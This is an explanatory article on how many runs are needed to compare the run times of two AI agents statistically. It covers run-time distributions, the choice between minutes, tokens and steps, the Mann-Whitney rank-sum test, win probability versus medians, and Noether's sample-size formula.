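# How many runs are needed to compare the run times of two AI systems

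## What is being compared when two AI systems are timed on the same task?

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop, called a harness, that lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web until it finishes a task. Developers, customers and safety testers often want to know which of two such systems finishes a given task sooner. But the same system takes a different amount of time on each attempt at a task, and sometimes fails. Comparing speed therefore means comparing two distributions of times, and the practical question is how many attempts each system must make before the evaluator can tell the distributions apart. Evaluators commonly use rank-based tests for this, which use the order of the times and ignore the sizes of the gaps.

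Suppose system A's median time to success on a task is 60 minutes and system B's is 30 minutes. Suppose also that both systems' times are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of the natural logarithm (the log-spread) is 1 for both. The middle 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, which here corresponds to times between about one-seventh of the median and seven times the median. The middle 95% of A's attempts therefore take from about 8 minutes to 7 hours, and B's take from about 4 minutes to 3.5 hours.

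Those ranges overlap almost entirely. If each system attempts the task once, A, the slower system, finishes first about 31% of the time. The ratio of the two times is even less informative. The true ratio of medians is 2, but in 95% of such pairs the observed ratio falls between A being 8 times faster and A being 32 times slower.

A log-spread of 1 is an assumption, perhaps a pessimistic one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair problems and counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Runs on the same problem differed by up to 30-fold, but on average, the run that used the most tokens out of a model's four used only about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. If token counts are log-normal, that twofold gap fits a log-spread of about a third, while a log-spread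 of 1 would typically give a seven- or eightfold gap. Run times may well vary more than token counts, because they also depend on the servers.

Evaluators cannot simply turn the variation off. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the same set of repair problems and found that two attempts by one agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, after which small differences grow into different strategies. Even at temperature zero, which should in theory make every attempt identical, attempts differed because of rounding, batching and parallel computation in the software that serves the model.

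### The run-time distribution

A run is one independent attempt by one AI system at one task, and its run time is the amount of resources it uses before it succeeds. Evaluators usually set a budget, a limit at which they stop an unfinished run. A run stopped at the budget is called a censored run. Success would have taken longer than the budget, by an unknown amount.

Computer scientists worked out how to describe such times for an older kind of program. A Las Vegas algorithm has randomness inside it, returns only correct solutions, and takes an unpredictable time to find one. Hoos and Stützle (1998), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, treat the run time as a random variable T and argue that the right object of study is its whole run-time distribution on a single problem:

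F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that a run has succeeded by time t.

To estimate it, they run the program n times with a very high cutoff. For each time t, they count the runs that had succeeded by then and divide by n, which includes the runs that never succeeded. An AI agent's run time is also unpredictable, but its answer is not guaranteed to be correct. An evaluator must therefore supply a grader and count a run as finished only when the grader accepts the result.

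A plot of F has time on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the share of successful runs on the vertical axis. The curve for each system climbs from left to right. For A and B it passes through these points:

| Time since the start | A: share of runs that have succeeded | B: share of runs that have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 24% | 50% |
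| 1 hour | 50% | 76% |
| 2 hours | 76% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 98% | over 99% |

The median is the time at which a curve reaches 50%. The curve's height at a given budget is the success rate under that budget. With a one-hour budget, half of A's runs and about a quarter of B's are censored. B's curve lies above A's everywhere, so B is faster at every budget. Hoos and Stützle describe this as B dominating A.

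When the curves cross, which system is faster depends on the time budget. If both medians stay the same but B has a log-spread of 2, B has more very quick runs and more very slow ones. The curves then cross at two hours, where each system has succeeded in 76% of its runs. An evaluator with a one-hour budget finds B ahead, 64% to 50%, while one with an eight-hour budget finds A ahead, 98% to 92%. Both are right, and more runs will not settle the disagreement, because "faster" has no single meaning for this pair.

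Hoos and Stützle give a real example with two search algorithms on one logic problem. The first algorithm has the higher success rate up to about 120 steps, but its rate then levels off at about 9% of runs, while the second's keeps rising. Restarting the first algorithm about every 57 steps, however, makes it about 24% faster than the second. A comparison that allows restarts therefore measures something different from one that gives each system a single long run.

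*Evaluating Randomized Algorithms*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, plots a similar crossing from 1,000 runs per curve. One algorithm solves about half of its runs within 10 steps but only about 80% eventually. Another solves 12% within 10 steps, overtakes the first at 60 steps, and eventually solves all of its runs. The plot also includes two curves for a single algorithm with identical settings, to show how much two sets of runs can differ by chance. The textbook recommends about 100 runs for a rough curve and 1,000 for a reasonably accurate one. Agent evaluations seldom come near those numbers. With five runs, the estimated curve rises in five jumps of 20 percentage points each.

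The mean can't be calculated when some runs fail, because those runs have no completion time. The median can also mislead. As the textbook points out, it ranks a system that succeeds slowly in 51% of runs above one that succeeds very quickly in 49%. Even when every run succeeds, the mean and standard deviation don't determine how long to wait for a given chance of success. Hoos and Stützle give the example of an algorithm for which both are 100 seconds. If its run times are exponentially distributed, it has a 99% chance of succeeding within 460 seconds. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the mean and standard deviation can guarantee that chance only within 1,100 seconds, and the mean alone only within 10,000.

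### Minutes, tokens or steps

The choice of unit, such as tokens, steps or minutes, can also change which system looks faster. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on a set of competition mathematics problems, both on its own and inside a harness called OpenCode. In the harness, the model wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens per attempt, but the attempts took 49.6% longer. A different model in a different harness showed the opposite pattern. Counting steps, the separate actions an agent takes, can also give a different ranking from time. In the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.6 took a median of 73 steps per run and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 166, but Grok's runs lasted 69 minutes and Gemini's 40. Both studies include failed attempts, and the second also counts grading time, so neither measured time to success.

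Wall-clock time is how long a user waits, and it includes a good deal that has nothing to do with the model. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent identical requests to commercial model services every hour for five days. Responses from Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 450 seconds, and on one of the days this model answered faster than the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B. Response times from other providers varied far less, so the run times of the two systems being compared may not vary equally.

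Tools add their own delays. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) broke down the run times of ten agent applications and found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them. In an automated research agent, 90% of the time went on experiments the agent had launched. The test harness can also be slow. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, reports that one widely available harness takes 2.8 seconds per click, including 2.1 seconds of fixed pauses in its code. Those pauses add three and a half minutes to a run of 100 clicks, whichever model is being tested.

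Delays that affect both systems at random widen both distributions, so the comparison needs more runs. Delays that affect one system more than the other are worse, because more runs will not remove the bias. If all of A's runs take place at a busy hour and all of B's at night, a test may detect a real difference in run time that comes from the time of day rather than the systems. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) therefore limits comparisons of wall-clock time to models on the same hardware platform and configuration. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports anecdotally that success rates fluctuate with the time of day, and advises running evaluations at several times and on several days. Alternating the runs of A and B goes further by exposing both systems to roughly the same conditions.

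Counting operations avoids the server problem. Hoos and Stützle often prefer such counts to processor time for this reason, and they convert counts into times using the time each operation takes. This works well when all operations take about the same time, but agents' operations don't. Chang and colleagues found that calls to the model within a single coding run differed by up to 30-fold in duration. Tokens are a finer measure than steps, but models split text into tokens differently, and an evaluator must say whether input tokens count. Input tokens usually far outnumber output tokens because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step.

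Whether to measure run time in minutes or tokens depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator who cares about how long people wait needs minutes, measured on the set-up those people will use, but tokens are better for comparing how much work two models do. In either case, the evaluator should choose the measure before seeing any results.

### Run time and time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress expressed in hours is the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, publishes for many leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours refer to how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI worked for two hours. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying professionals to do it, and then fits a curve showing how the AI's probability of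 success changes as the human time grows. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success.

An AI's horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to a note by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026). GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and calculating this does not require timing GPT-5. The author adds that AIs are usually much faster than humans on the tasks they solve. METR does not publish the AIs' own times, on the grounds that they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

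Suppose the task takes a human expert four hours. We can't infer anything about the horizons of A and B from their median run times of 60 and 30 minutes. A is slower but could have the longer horizon if it succeeds on harder tasks where B fails.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

After running both systems, the evaluator has two lists of times and wants to know whether the difference between them could be due to chance. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same run-time distribution, and measures how surprising the data would be if that hypothesis were true.

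Suppose each system makes four runs and all four of B's finish sooner than any of A's. If the null hypothesis holds, B's runs are equally likely to take any of the 70 possible sets of four places in the finishing order. Only two of those sets, the first four places and the last four, are this lopsided, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is 2/70, or 2.9%. This probability is the p-value. People often misread it as the probability that the systems are equal, but it is calculated by assuming that they are. With one run of each system, there are only two possible orders, both equally lopsided, so the p-value is 1 however far apart the two times are.

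The evaluator sets the significance level beforehand, usually at 5%, and counts a p-value at or below it as a detected difference. If the systems are in fact the same, a detected difference is a false positive. The significance level limits how often this happens, but only for one planned test. An evaluator who tries minutes, tokens and steps and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value will announce false differences more than 5% of the time. "Two-sided" means that the test counts surprisingly large differences in either direction, as the calculation above did.

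Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Suppose B is twice as fast as A, the log-spread is 1 as before, and each system gets four runs. To reach significance at the 5% level, every run of one system must be faster than every run of the other, because the next most lopsided orders give a p-value of 4/70, or 5.7%. All four of B's runs beat all four of A's only about 8% of the time. A test with four runs of each system would therefore miss this twofold difference more than nine times out of ten, so a failure to detect a difference would not show that the systems are equally fast.

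Power increases with more runs, a larger true difference, or a smaller log-spread. By the usual convention, a study should have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a true difference. Unless stated otherwise, the number of runs "needed" is the number that reaches this standard.

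## Does a rank-based test detect a difference in medians?

A rank-based test does not necessarily detect a difference in medians. The rank-sum test, the standard rank-based test for two groups, detects whether one system's runs tend to finish before the other's, which can happen even when the medians are equal. But if the two run-time distributions have the same shape on a log scale, the system whose runs tend to finish first also has the lower median, and an evaluator can convert a ratio of medians into the quantity that the test measures.

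### The rank-sum test by hand

Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published an equivalent version in 1947, according to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*. The test is therefore also called the Mann-Whitney U test or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test.

Say A and B have each succeeded in five runs, with these times in minutes:

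- A: 24, 41, 66, 110, 190
- B: 9, 18, 33, 52, 75

Mann and Whitney's version counts pairs. Matching every run of B with every run of A gives 25 pairs. B's 9-minute and 18-minute runs each beat all five of A's, its 33-minute run beats four, its 52-minute run beats three and its 75-minute run beats two. The total, called U, is 19, and a tie would have added half a win. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.76, which estimates the win probability of B:

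win probability = P(B's time < A's time) + ½ P(the times are equal).

Wilcoxon's version ranks all ten times from fastest to slowest and adds up the ranks of one system. A's runs rank 3rd, 5th, 7th, 9th and 10th, so its rank sum is 34. The smallest possible rank sum for five runs is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and 34 − 15 is 19 again.

Software researchers often report the same number as the Vargha-Delaney effect size, Â₁₂, after Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, give the formula

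Â₁₂ = (R/m − (m + 1)/2) / n,

where R is the rank sum of the first system, m is its number of runs and n is the other system's. For A this is (34/5 − 3)/5 = 0.76. The direction needs care, because Â₁₂ is the chance that the first system has the *higher* value. With run times, a high Â₁₂ for A means that A is slower.

To judge whether 19 wins out of 25 is surprising, the evaluator compares it with what would happen if both systems' run times had the same distribution. U would then have a mean of mn/2 and a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12. Here the mean is 12.5 and the variance is 22.9, so the standard deviation is 4.8. The observed count is 1.36 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.17. With only five runs per system, the evaluator can also count the possibilities exactly. Of the 252 possible finishing orders, 56 are at least this lopsided in either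 direction, so the exact p-value is 0.22. B would have needed to win at least 23 of the 25 pairs to reach the 5% level.

With seven runs or fewer in total, no result can reach that level, as *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* notes.

U depends only on the order of the run times, so it would still be 19 if A's slowest run had taken 190 hours instead of 190 minutes. Replacing every time with its logarithm wouldn't change U either.

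### Equal medians, unequal chances of winning

Two other systems, C and D, have these run times:

- C: 1, 2, 20, 21, 22
- D: 18, 19, 20, 50, 51

Both medians are 20 minutes. C's two quickest runs beat all five of D's, its 20-minute run beats two and ties with one, and its two slowest runs beat two each. Counting the tie as half a win, C wins 16.5 of the 25 comparisons, a win probability of 0.66. Five runs of each system are too few for the difference to be significant, but with 50 runs of each in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.005. An evaluator who then reported a significant difference in medians would be wrong, because both medians would still be 20 minutes.

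The medians are the less informative summary here. C has succeeded in a larger share of its runs than D at most budgets, and in an equal share at the rest. The medians are equal only because the two curves meet at the point where half the runs have succeeded.

Medians and win probability can even point in opposite directions. Divine, Norton and colleagues constructed an example in *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* (2018), with 15 values in each group. Read as run times in minutes, they are:

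- first system: 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 99, 101, 101, 102, 102, 102, 103, 103
- second system: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 105, 105, 106, 106, 106, 107, 107

The first system's median run time is 99 and the second's is 9, yet the first is faster in 72% of pairs, with a p-value of 0.046. Each median is the group's eighth-fastest run, so the gap between the medians depends on just one run in each group. This example is invented, but Divine and colleagues also give a real one, a trial of aromatherapy for nausea in which two groups had the same median change but the p-value was below 0.001.

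Agents could plausibly produce such data. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts by one agent often diverge early into different strategies. If one strategy takes minutes and the other takes hours, a change in a single run can move the median from one cluster of run times to the other.

A win probability of 0.5 means that, in a random pair of runs, A's time minus B's is as likely to be positive as negative. The median of that difference is therefore zero, which is how *The robusTest package* (2022) states the hypothesis. The two systems can still have different medians.

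Many textbooks nonetheless say that the test compares medians, and many others say its null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the second version is wrong too, and that the true null hypothesis is a win probability of 0.5. In each of 10,000 repetitions, he drew 1,000 values from each of two bell curves with the same center, one 30 times as wide as the other. The share of pairs won averaged 0.50000, even though the distributions differ. He also cites a 1951 proof by Van Dantzig that, with enough data, the test will detect any win probability other than 0.5, and that at small significance levels these are the only differences it is sure to detect.

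This is right about what the test can find, but the variance formula above still assumes identical distributions. In Grendár's simulation, the share of pairs won had a standard deviation of 0.0155, while the formula gives 0.0129. A nominal 5% test would therefore find a difference about 10% of the time, even though neither system tends to win. That case is extreme; with log-normal times, equal medians, equal run counts and log-spreads of 1 and 2, the rate is only about 6%. Unequal run counts can make the problem much worse. The Brunner-Munzel test is designed to handle this problem and doesn't assume identical distributions.

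A difference in shape can mislead an evaluator who cares about medians, especially when there are many runs. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, drew samples from pairs of skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians but standard deviations that differed by 5% to 50%. For his log-normal distributions, the rank-sum test found a difference in 5.2% of comparisons with 10 observations per group, 9.6% with 50, and 54% with 1,000. The win probabilities did differ from 0.5, by up to 0.08, so the test was detecting a real difference, but not one in medians. A modest difference in spread will therefore rarely produce a significant result by itself with ten runs per system, but often will with a thousand.

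Win probability can also rank three or more systems in a circle, which can't happen when they are ranked by median. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives an example with three groups of three values: (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). If these are run times, the first system beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairs.

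### From a ratio of medians to a win probability

The ratio of medians and the win probability agree when one system's times are distributed like a constant multiple of the other's. If A's times have the same distribution as B's multiplied by 2, then A's median, mean and every percentile are twice B's. For a fixed distribution shape, the ratio of medians determines the win probability, and a ratio of 1 corresponds to a win probability of 0.5.

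Statistics texts usually state this condition as a shift, which adds the same constant to every value. Divine and colleagues object that shifts are often absurd for quantities that can't be negative. If A's times were B's plus 30 minutes, A could never finish in under half an hour. Multiplying every value by a constant avoids this problem. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a shift and doesn't change the ranks.

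For log-normal times, the conversion takes three steps. Let k be the ratio of medians and s the log-spread of both systems.

1. The logarithms of A's and B's times follow bell curves whose centers are ln k apart, each with variance s².
2. The difference between two independent draws, ln(A's time) − ln(B's time), follows a bell curve with center ln k and variance 2s².
3. B wins when this difference is positive, so

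win probability of B = Φ(ln k / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. With k = 2 and s = 1, the fraction is 0.693/1.414 = 0.49, and Φ(0.49) = 0.69. The same method, applied to heights instead of log times, gives the textbook result in East Carolina University's *CL* that a random young man is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time.

Run times are exponential when a system has the same chance of succeeding in every minute, however long it has been running. If B's median is 1/k of A's, B succeeds at k times A's rate. The win probability, which is the chance that B finishes first, is B's share of the combined rate, or k/(1 + k). For k = 2 this is 0.67.

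| Ratio of medians | Log-normal, log-spread 1/3 | Log-normal, log-spread 1 | Log-normal, log-spread 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

When the medians differ twofold, the system with the lower median can thus be faster in barely more than half of random pairs of runs or in nearly all of them, depending on the log-spread. Similarly, a win probability of 0.69 could come from a ratio of medians of 1.26, 2 or 4.

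If the log-spreads differ, √(s_A² + s_B²) replaces s√2 in the formula. Equal medians still give a win probability of exactly 0.5, so for log-normal times the system with the lower median always has the higher win probability. Disagreements between the two measures, like those above, require at least one distribution that is lopsided or has several humps even on a log scale.

### Tools that do address medians

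Mood's median test is the most direct test for a difference in medians. The evaluator pools all the runs, finds the overall median, and counts how many runs of each system fall above it. If the systems have the same median, about half of each system's runs should fall above the pooled median. In the ten runs of A and B, the pooled median lies between 41 and 52 minutes. Three of A's five runs and two of B's five fall above it. This is the most even split possible with five runs each, so the p-value is 1.

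Mood's median test uses only which side of the combined median each run falls on. In *median test*, a 2010 mailing-list reply to a researcher with data from mice, Frank Harrell compares using it to discarding about a third of the animals. For bell-curve data, he puts the efficiency of the rank-sum test at 3/π, or 95%, and that of the median test at 2/π, or 64%, both relative to the t-test, the standard comparison of means. For log-normal times, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, Mood's test therefore needs about 150 runs to match the rank-sum test with 100. Mood's test can save time on slow tasks, however, because observation can end once the combined median is known (*Smoothed nonparametric two-sample tests*, 2017). An evaluator who starts all the runs together could stop when just over half have succeeded.

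A confidence interval for each system's median is often more useful than a test. One method works for any continuous distribution, because each run has an even chance of falling below the true median. With ten runs, the chance that fewer than two fall below the median, or fewer than two above it, is 22/1,024, so the interval from the second-fastest run to the second-slowest contains the median 98% of the time. For A, this interval would typically extend from about 22 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes. With five runs, even the range from fastest to slowest contains the median only 94% of the time, so this method can't give a 95% interval.

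The ratio of two sample medians is more uncertain than either median alone. For log-normal times, the logarithm of a sample median has a standard error of about s√(π/(2n)), where n is the number of runs and s is the log-spread. The logarithm of the ratio of two such medians has a standard error of about s√(π/n). With ten runs each and a log-spread of 1, that is 0.56, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.56 = 1.10 either way on the log scale, which is a factor of 3 in the ratio itself. If the true ratio is 2, 95% of experiments will give an observed ratio between 0.67 and 6, and the slower system will appear faster in about one in ten. With a hundred runs each, the factor falls to 1.4.

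An evaluator can get a better estimate by comparing every run of A with every run of B. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, applied to log times, is the median of all the differences between a log time of A and a log time of B. Exponentiating it gives the median of all the ratios of A's times to B's. The ten runs of A and B give 25 ratios, with a median of 41/18, or about 2.3. The ratio of the sample medians is 66/33, or 2.

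Its confidence interval contains every ratio that the rank-sum test does not reject when all of B's times are multiplied by that ratio. Grendár describes this procedure for differences, and it works equally well for ratios. For these data, the interval runs from the third-smallest of the 25 ratios (0.55) to the third-largest (10.6). With ten runs of each system and a log-spread of 1, such an interval typically extends a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, compared with 3 for the sample medians.

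The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is more precise, but it estimates the ratio of medians only if one system's times are a constant multiple of the other's, or if both distributions are symmetric on a log scale. Otherwise it estimates the median of the ratio between a random run of one system and a random run of the other, which can be quite different. For C and D, whose medians are equal, the ratio of medians is 1 but the estimate is 2.4.

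### Which one to report

Arcuri and Briand recommend the rank-sum test together with Â₁₂ for comparing randomized algorithms, partly because an effect size without units can be compared across problems of very different lengths. A difference of 100 steps may be enormous on one problem and trivial on another, but a win probability of 0.7 means the same on both. People also want to know which system will probably finish first if both start now, and the win probability shows this.

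The win probability doesn't measure how much time the faster system saves. Two very consistent systems with medians of 60 and 59 minutes and a log-spread of 0.01 have a win probability of 0.88, although their medians differ by only one minute. A median is in minutes or tokens, so a team can compare it with a deadline or a price. Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, urges medical researchers to describe the practically important features of their data instead of only quoting a p-value. Divine and colleagues accept that a summary in the original units is useful, but warn against printing medians beside a rank-sum p-value as though one explained the other. They prefer to report the p-value with the win probability or its odds.

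Reporting both the win probability and the medians requires no extra runs, since they come from the same data. The p-value should appear next to the win probability, and each median should have its own interval. If the system with the lower median run time has the lower win probability, the evaluator should plot the run-time distributions before calling either system faster.

Neither number determines the total time for many runs, which depends on the mean. Suppose B's median is still 30 minutes but its log-spread is 2, and A is unchanged. B then has the lower median and is faster in 62% of pairs, but its mean run time is 222 minutes, compared with 99 for A.

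## How many runs are needed to detect a given speed difference?

If systems A and B have median run times of 60 and 30 minutes and both log-spreads are 1, an evaluator needs about 37 runs of each to detect the difference. If B's median were 48 minutes, the evaluator would need about 333 of each. These counts come from a formula in Gottfried Noether's 1987 paper, *Sample size determination for some common nonparametric tests*. Its inputs are the significance level, the power and the win probability, p.

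### Noether's formula

The rank-sum test counts U, the number of pairs in which B's run is faster than A's. Noether's formula finds how many runs it takes for a real difference to push U clear of the range that chance alone would produce. Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, give the derivation in an appendix. With n runs of each system, it goes like this:

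1. If the systems have the same run-time distribution, U has a mean of n²/2 and a variance of n²(2n + 1)/12. Call the square root of that variance σ₀.
2. If B's win probability is p, the mean of U is n²p, because there are n² pairs and B wins each with probability p.
3. A two-sided 5% test detects a difference when U is at least 1.96σ₀ away from n²/2. The chance of this happening in the wrong direction is negligible.
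4. Noether assumes that the standard deviation of U is still σ₀ when the systems differ. The power is then the chance that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds 1.96 − n²(p − 0.5)/σ₀.
5. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above −0.84, 80% power requires n²(p − 0.5)/σ₀ = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.
6. Squaring both sides and inserting σ₀² gives 12n²(p − 0.5)²/(2n + 1) = 7.85.
7. Replacing 2n + 1 with 2n, which makes little difference when n is large, leaves 6n(p − 0.5)² = 7.85, and therefore

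n ≈ 1.31/(p − 0.5)².

For A and B, p is 0.688, so n is 1.31/0.188², or about 37 runs of each system. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 in step 5, which changes 1.31 to 1.75 and raises n to about 50. The general formula also allows unequal run counts, which a later section covers.

The win probability depends on the ratio of medians and on the shape of the distributions, so the run counts do too:

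| Ratio of medians | B's median if A's is 60 minutes | Runs of each system, log-normal with log-spread 1 | Runs of each system, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 48 minutes | 333 | 424 |
| 1.5 | 40 minutes | 103 | 131 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 37 | 47 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 17 | 21 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 12 | 15 |

Exponential times need more runs because they vary more, with a log-spread of 1.28. The next section gives counts for other log-spreads.

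This many runs can take hundreds of hours. A log-normal distribution with a log-spread of 1 has a mean 1.65 times its median, so 37 runs of A and 37 of B together take about 92 hours if every run continues until it succeeds. Detecting a ratio of 1.25 takes about 990 hours.

### Why small differences need so many runs

The share of pairs that B wins varies by chance, and this variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. To detect a gap half as large, the evaluator must halve the variation, which takes four times as many runs.

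For run times, halving the gap means halving the logarithm of the ratio of medians, which is the same as taking the square root of the ratio. Halving the gap three times from a ratio of 4 gives ratios of 2, 1.41 and 1.19. At a log-spread of 1, the run counts for these four ratios, from largest to smallest, are 12, 37, 140 and 550. The first halving multiplies the count by 3.2, the second by 3.8 and the third by 3.9. The first factor is well below 4 because the win probability p can't exceed 1, so going from a twofold to a fourfold ratio doesn't double p − 0.5.

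For small differences, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 16.4s²/(ln k)², where s is the log-spread and k is the ratio of medians. This is almost identical to the usual rule of thumb for comparing two means with a t-test, which is 16 times the squared standard deviation divided by the squared difference between the means.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, applied that rule to coding agents. They gave three agents the same machine-learning task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. They measured the quality of the result rather than the run time, but the arithmetic is the same. On one model, the widest gap between two agents was about 0.6 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 39 runs of each agent. On another, the widest gap was 0.4 standard deviations, which takes 113 runs of each.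 For run times whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, these gaps would mean that the slower agent's median time was about 1.9 and 1.5 times the faster agent's. When they compared averages of three runs per agent, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The same pattern appears when each run covers a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-percentage-point gain in success rate on 500 software tasks takes about 9 passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

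### How accurate the formula is

Noether's assumption in step 4 is only approximately true. When B wins most pairs, U varies less than it would if the systems were equal, and if B won every pair, U wouldn't vary at all. For A and B, the variance of U is about 82% of the value Noether assumes.

This smaller variance makes the true power higher than Noether's formula predicts when U's mean is past the threshold for significance, because fewer experiments fall short of the threshold. If the mean is below the threshold, fewer experiments reach it, so the true power is lower than predicted. When the mean is at the threshold, the power is 50% whatever the variance.

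Mollan and colleagues measured the error by simulation. For sample sizes below 20, they generated 100,000 pairs of samples with a known win probability, applied the rank-sum test to each pair, and counted how often it found a difference. Here are their results for bell-shaped data, which also hold for log-normal run times because taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks. The second column gives the win probabilities as ratios of medians.

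| Win probability | Ratio of medians at log-spread 1 | Power with 6 runs each: simulated | Noether | Power with 15 runs each: simulated | Noether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 18% | 22% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 28% | 32% | 67% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 3.3 | 40% | 44% | 85% | 81% |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 56% | 56% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.90 | 6.1 | 75% | 67% | over 99% | 97% |

With 15 runs of each system, a test has 85% power if B is faster in 80% of pairs, but only 47% if B is faster in 70%. With six runs of each, the test misses the difference a quarter of the time even if B is faster in 90% of pairs.

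Mollan and colleagues repeated the simulation with exponential data and with data from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. For a given win probability, the power never changed by more than three percentage points. An evaluator who can estimate the win probability therefore doesn't need to know much about the shape of the run-time distributions, as long as it is similar for both systems.

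*On power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test* (Shieh, Jan and Randles, 2006) gives a more accurate method, which replaces σ₀ in step 4 with the actual standard deviation of U. For 90% power in a one-sided 5% test on bell-shaped data, this method gives a total of 400 observations for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 406 from Noether's method. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the totals are 18 and 24. In the paper's simulations using its own sample sizes, the test's power was between 89.9% and 90.8%.

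Shieh and colleagues conclude that Noether's formula is reliable for shifts up to half a standard deviation, which is a ratio of medians of 1.65 when the log-spread is 1. Vollandt and Horn's earlier paper, *Evaluation of Noether's Method of Sample Size Determination for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney Test* (1997), found the formula reliable for large differences too, but it compared the formula with a method that uses an upper bound on the variance of U. Shieh and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show how far the formula's results are from the true values.

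The disagreement matters little for planning a comparison of run times. At 80% power, Shieh's method lowers the count from 37 to 36 for a twofold difference and from 17 to 15 for a threefold difference, so an evaluator who uses Noether's formula would do one or two more runs than needed.

Ties cause much larger errors. *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) gives an example in which rats' nasal damage is scored from 0 to 3, so most pairs tie. The study needs 85 rats per group, while Noether's formula gives 134. In another example, with three categories of kidney health and a target of 90% power, the study needs 877 and the formula gives 2,667. Step counts on a short task will often tie, though run times in minutes rarely do.

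The formula can also give too few runs when one system's times are much more spread out than the other's, because U may then vary more than σ₀ implies. In Mollan and colleagues' simulations with six observations per group, power fell as one group's standard deviation rose to four times the other's, even though the win probability stayed the same, and the drop was smaller with 15 per group.

### The smallest number of runs that can work

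With very few runs, the rank-sum test can't reach significance however large the difference is. Three runs of each system can finish in 20 orders, if runs of the same system are treated as interchangeable, so even when every run of one system is faster than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

| Runs of each system | Possible finishing orders | Smallest two-sided p-value |
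|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

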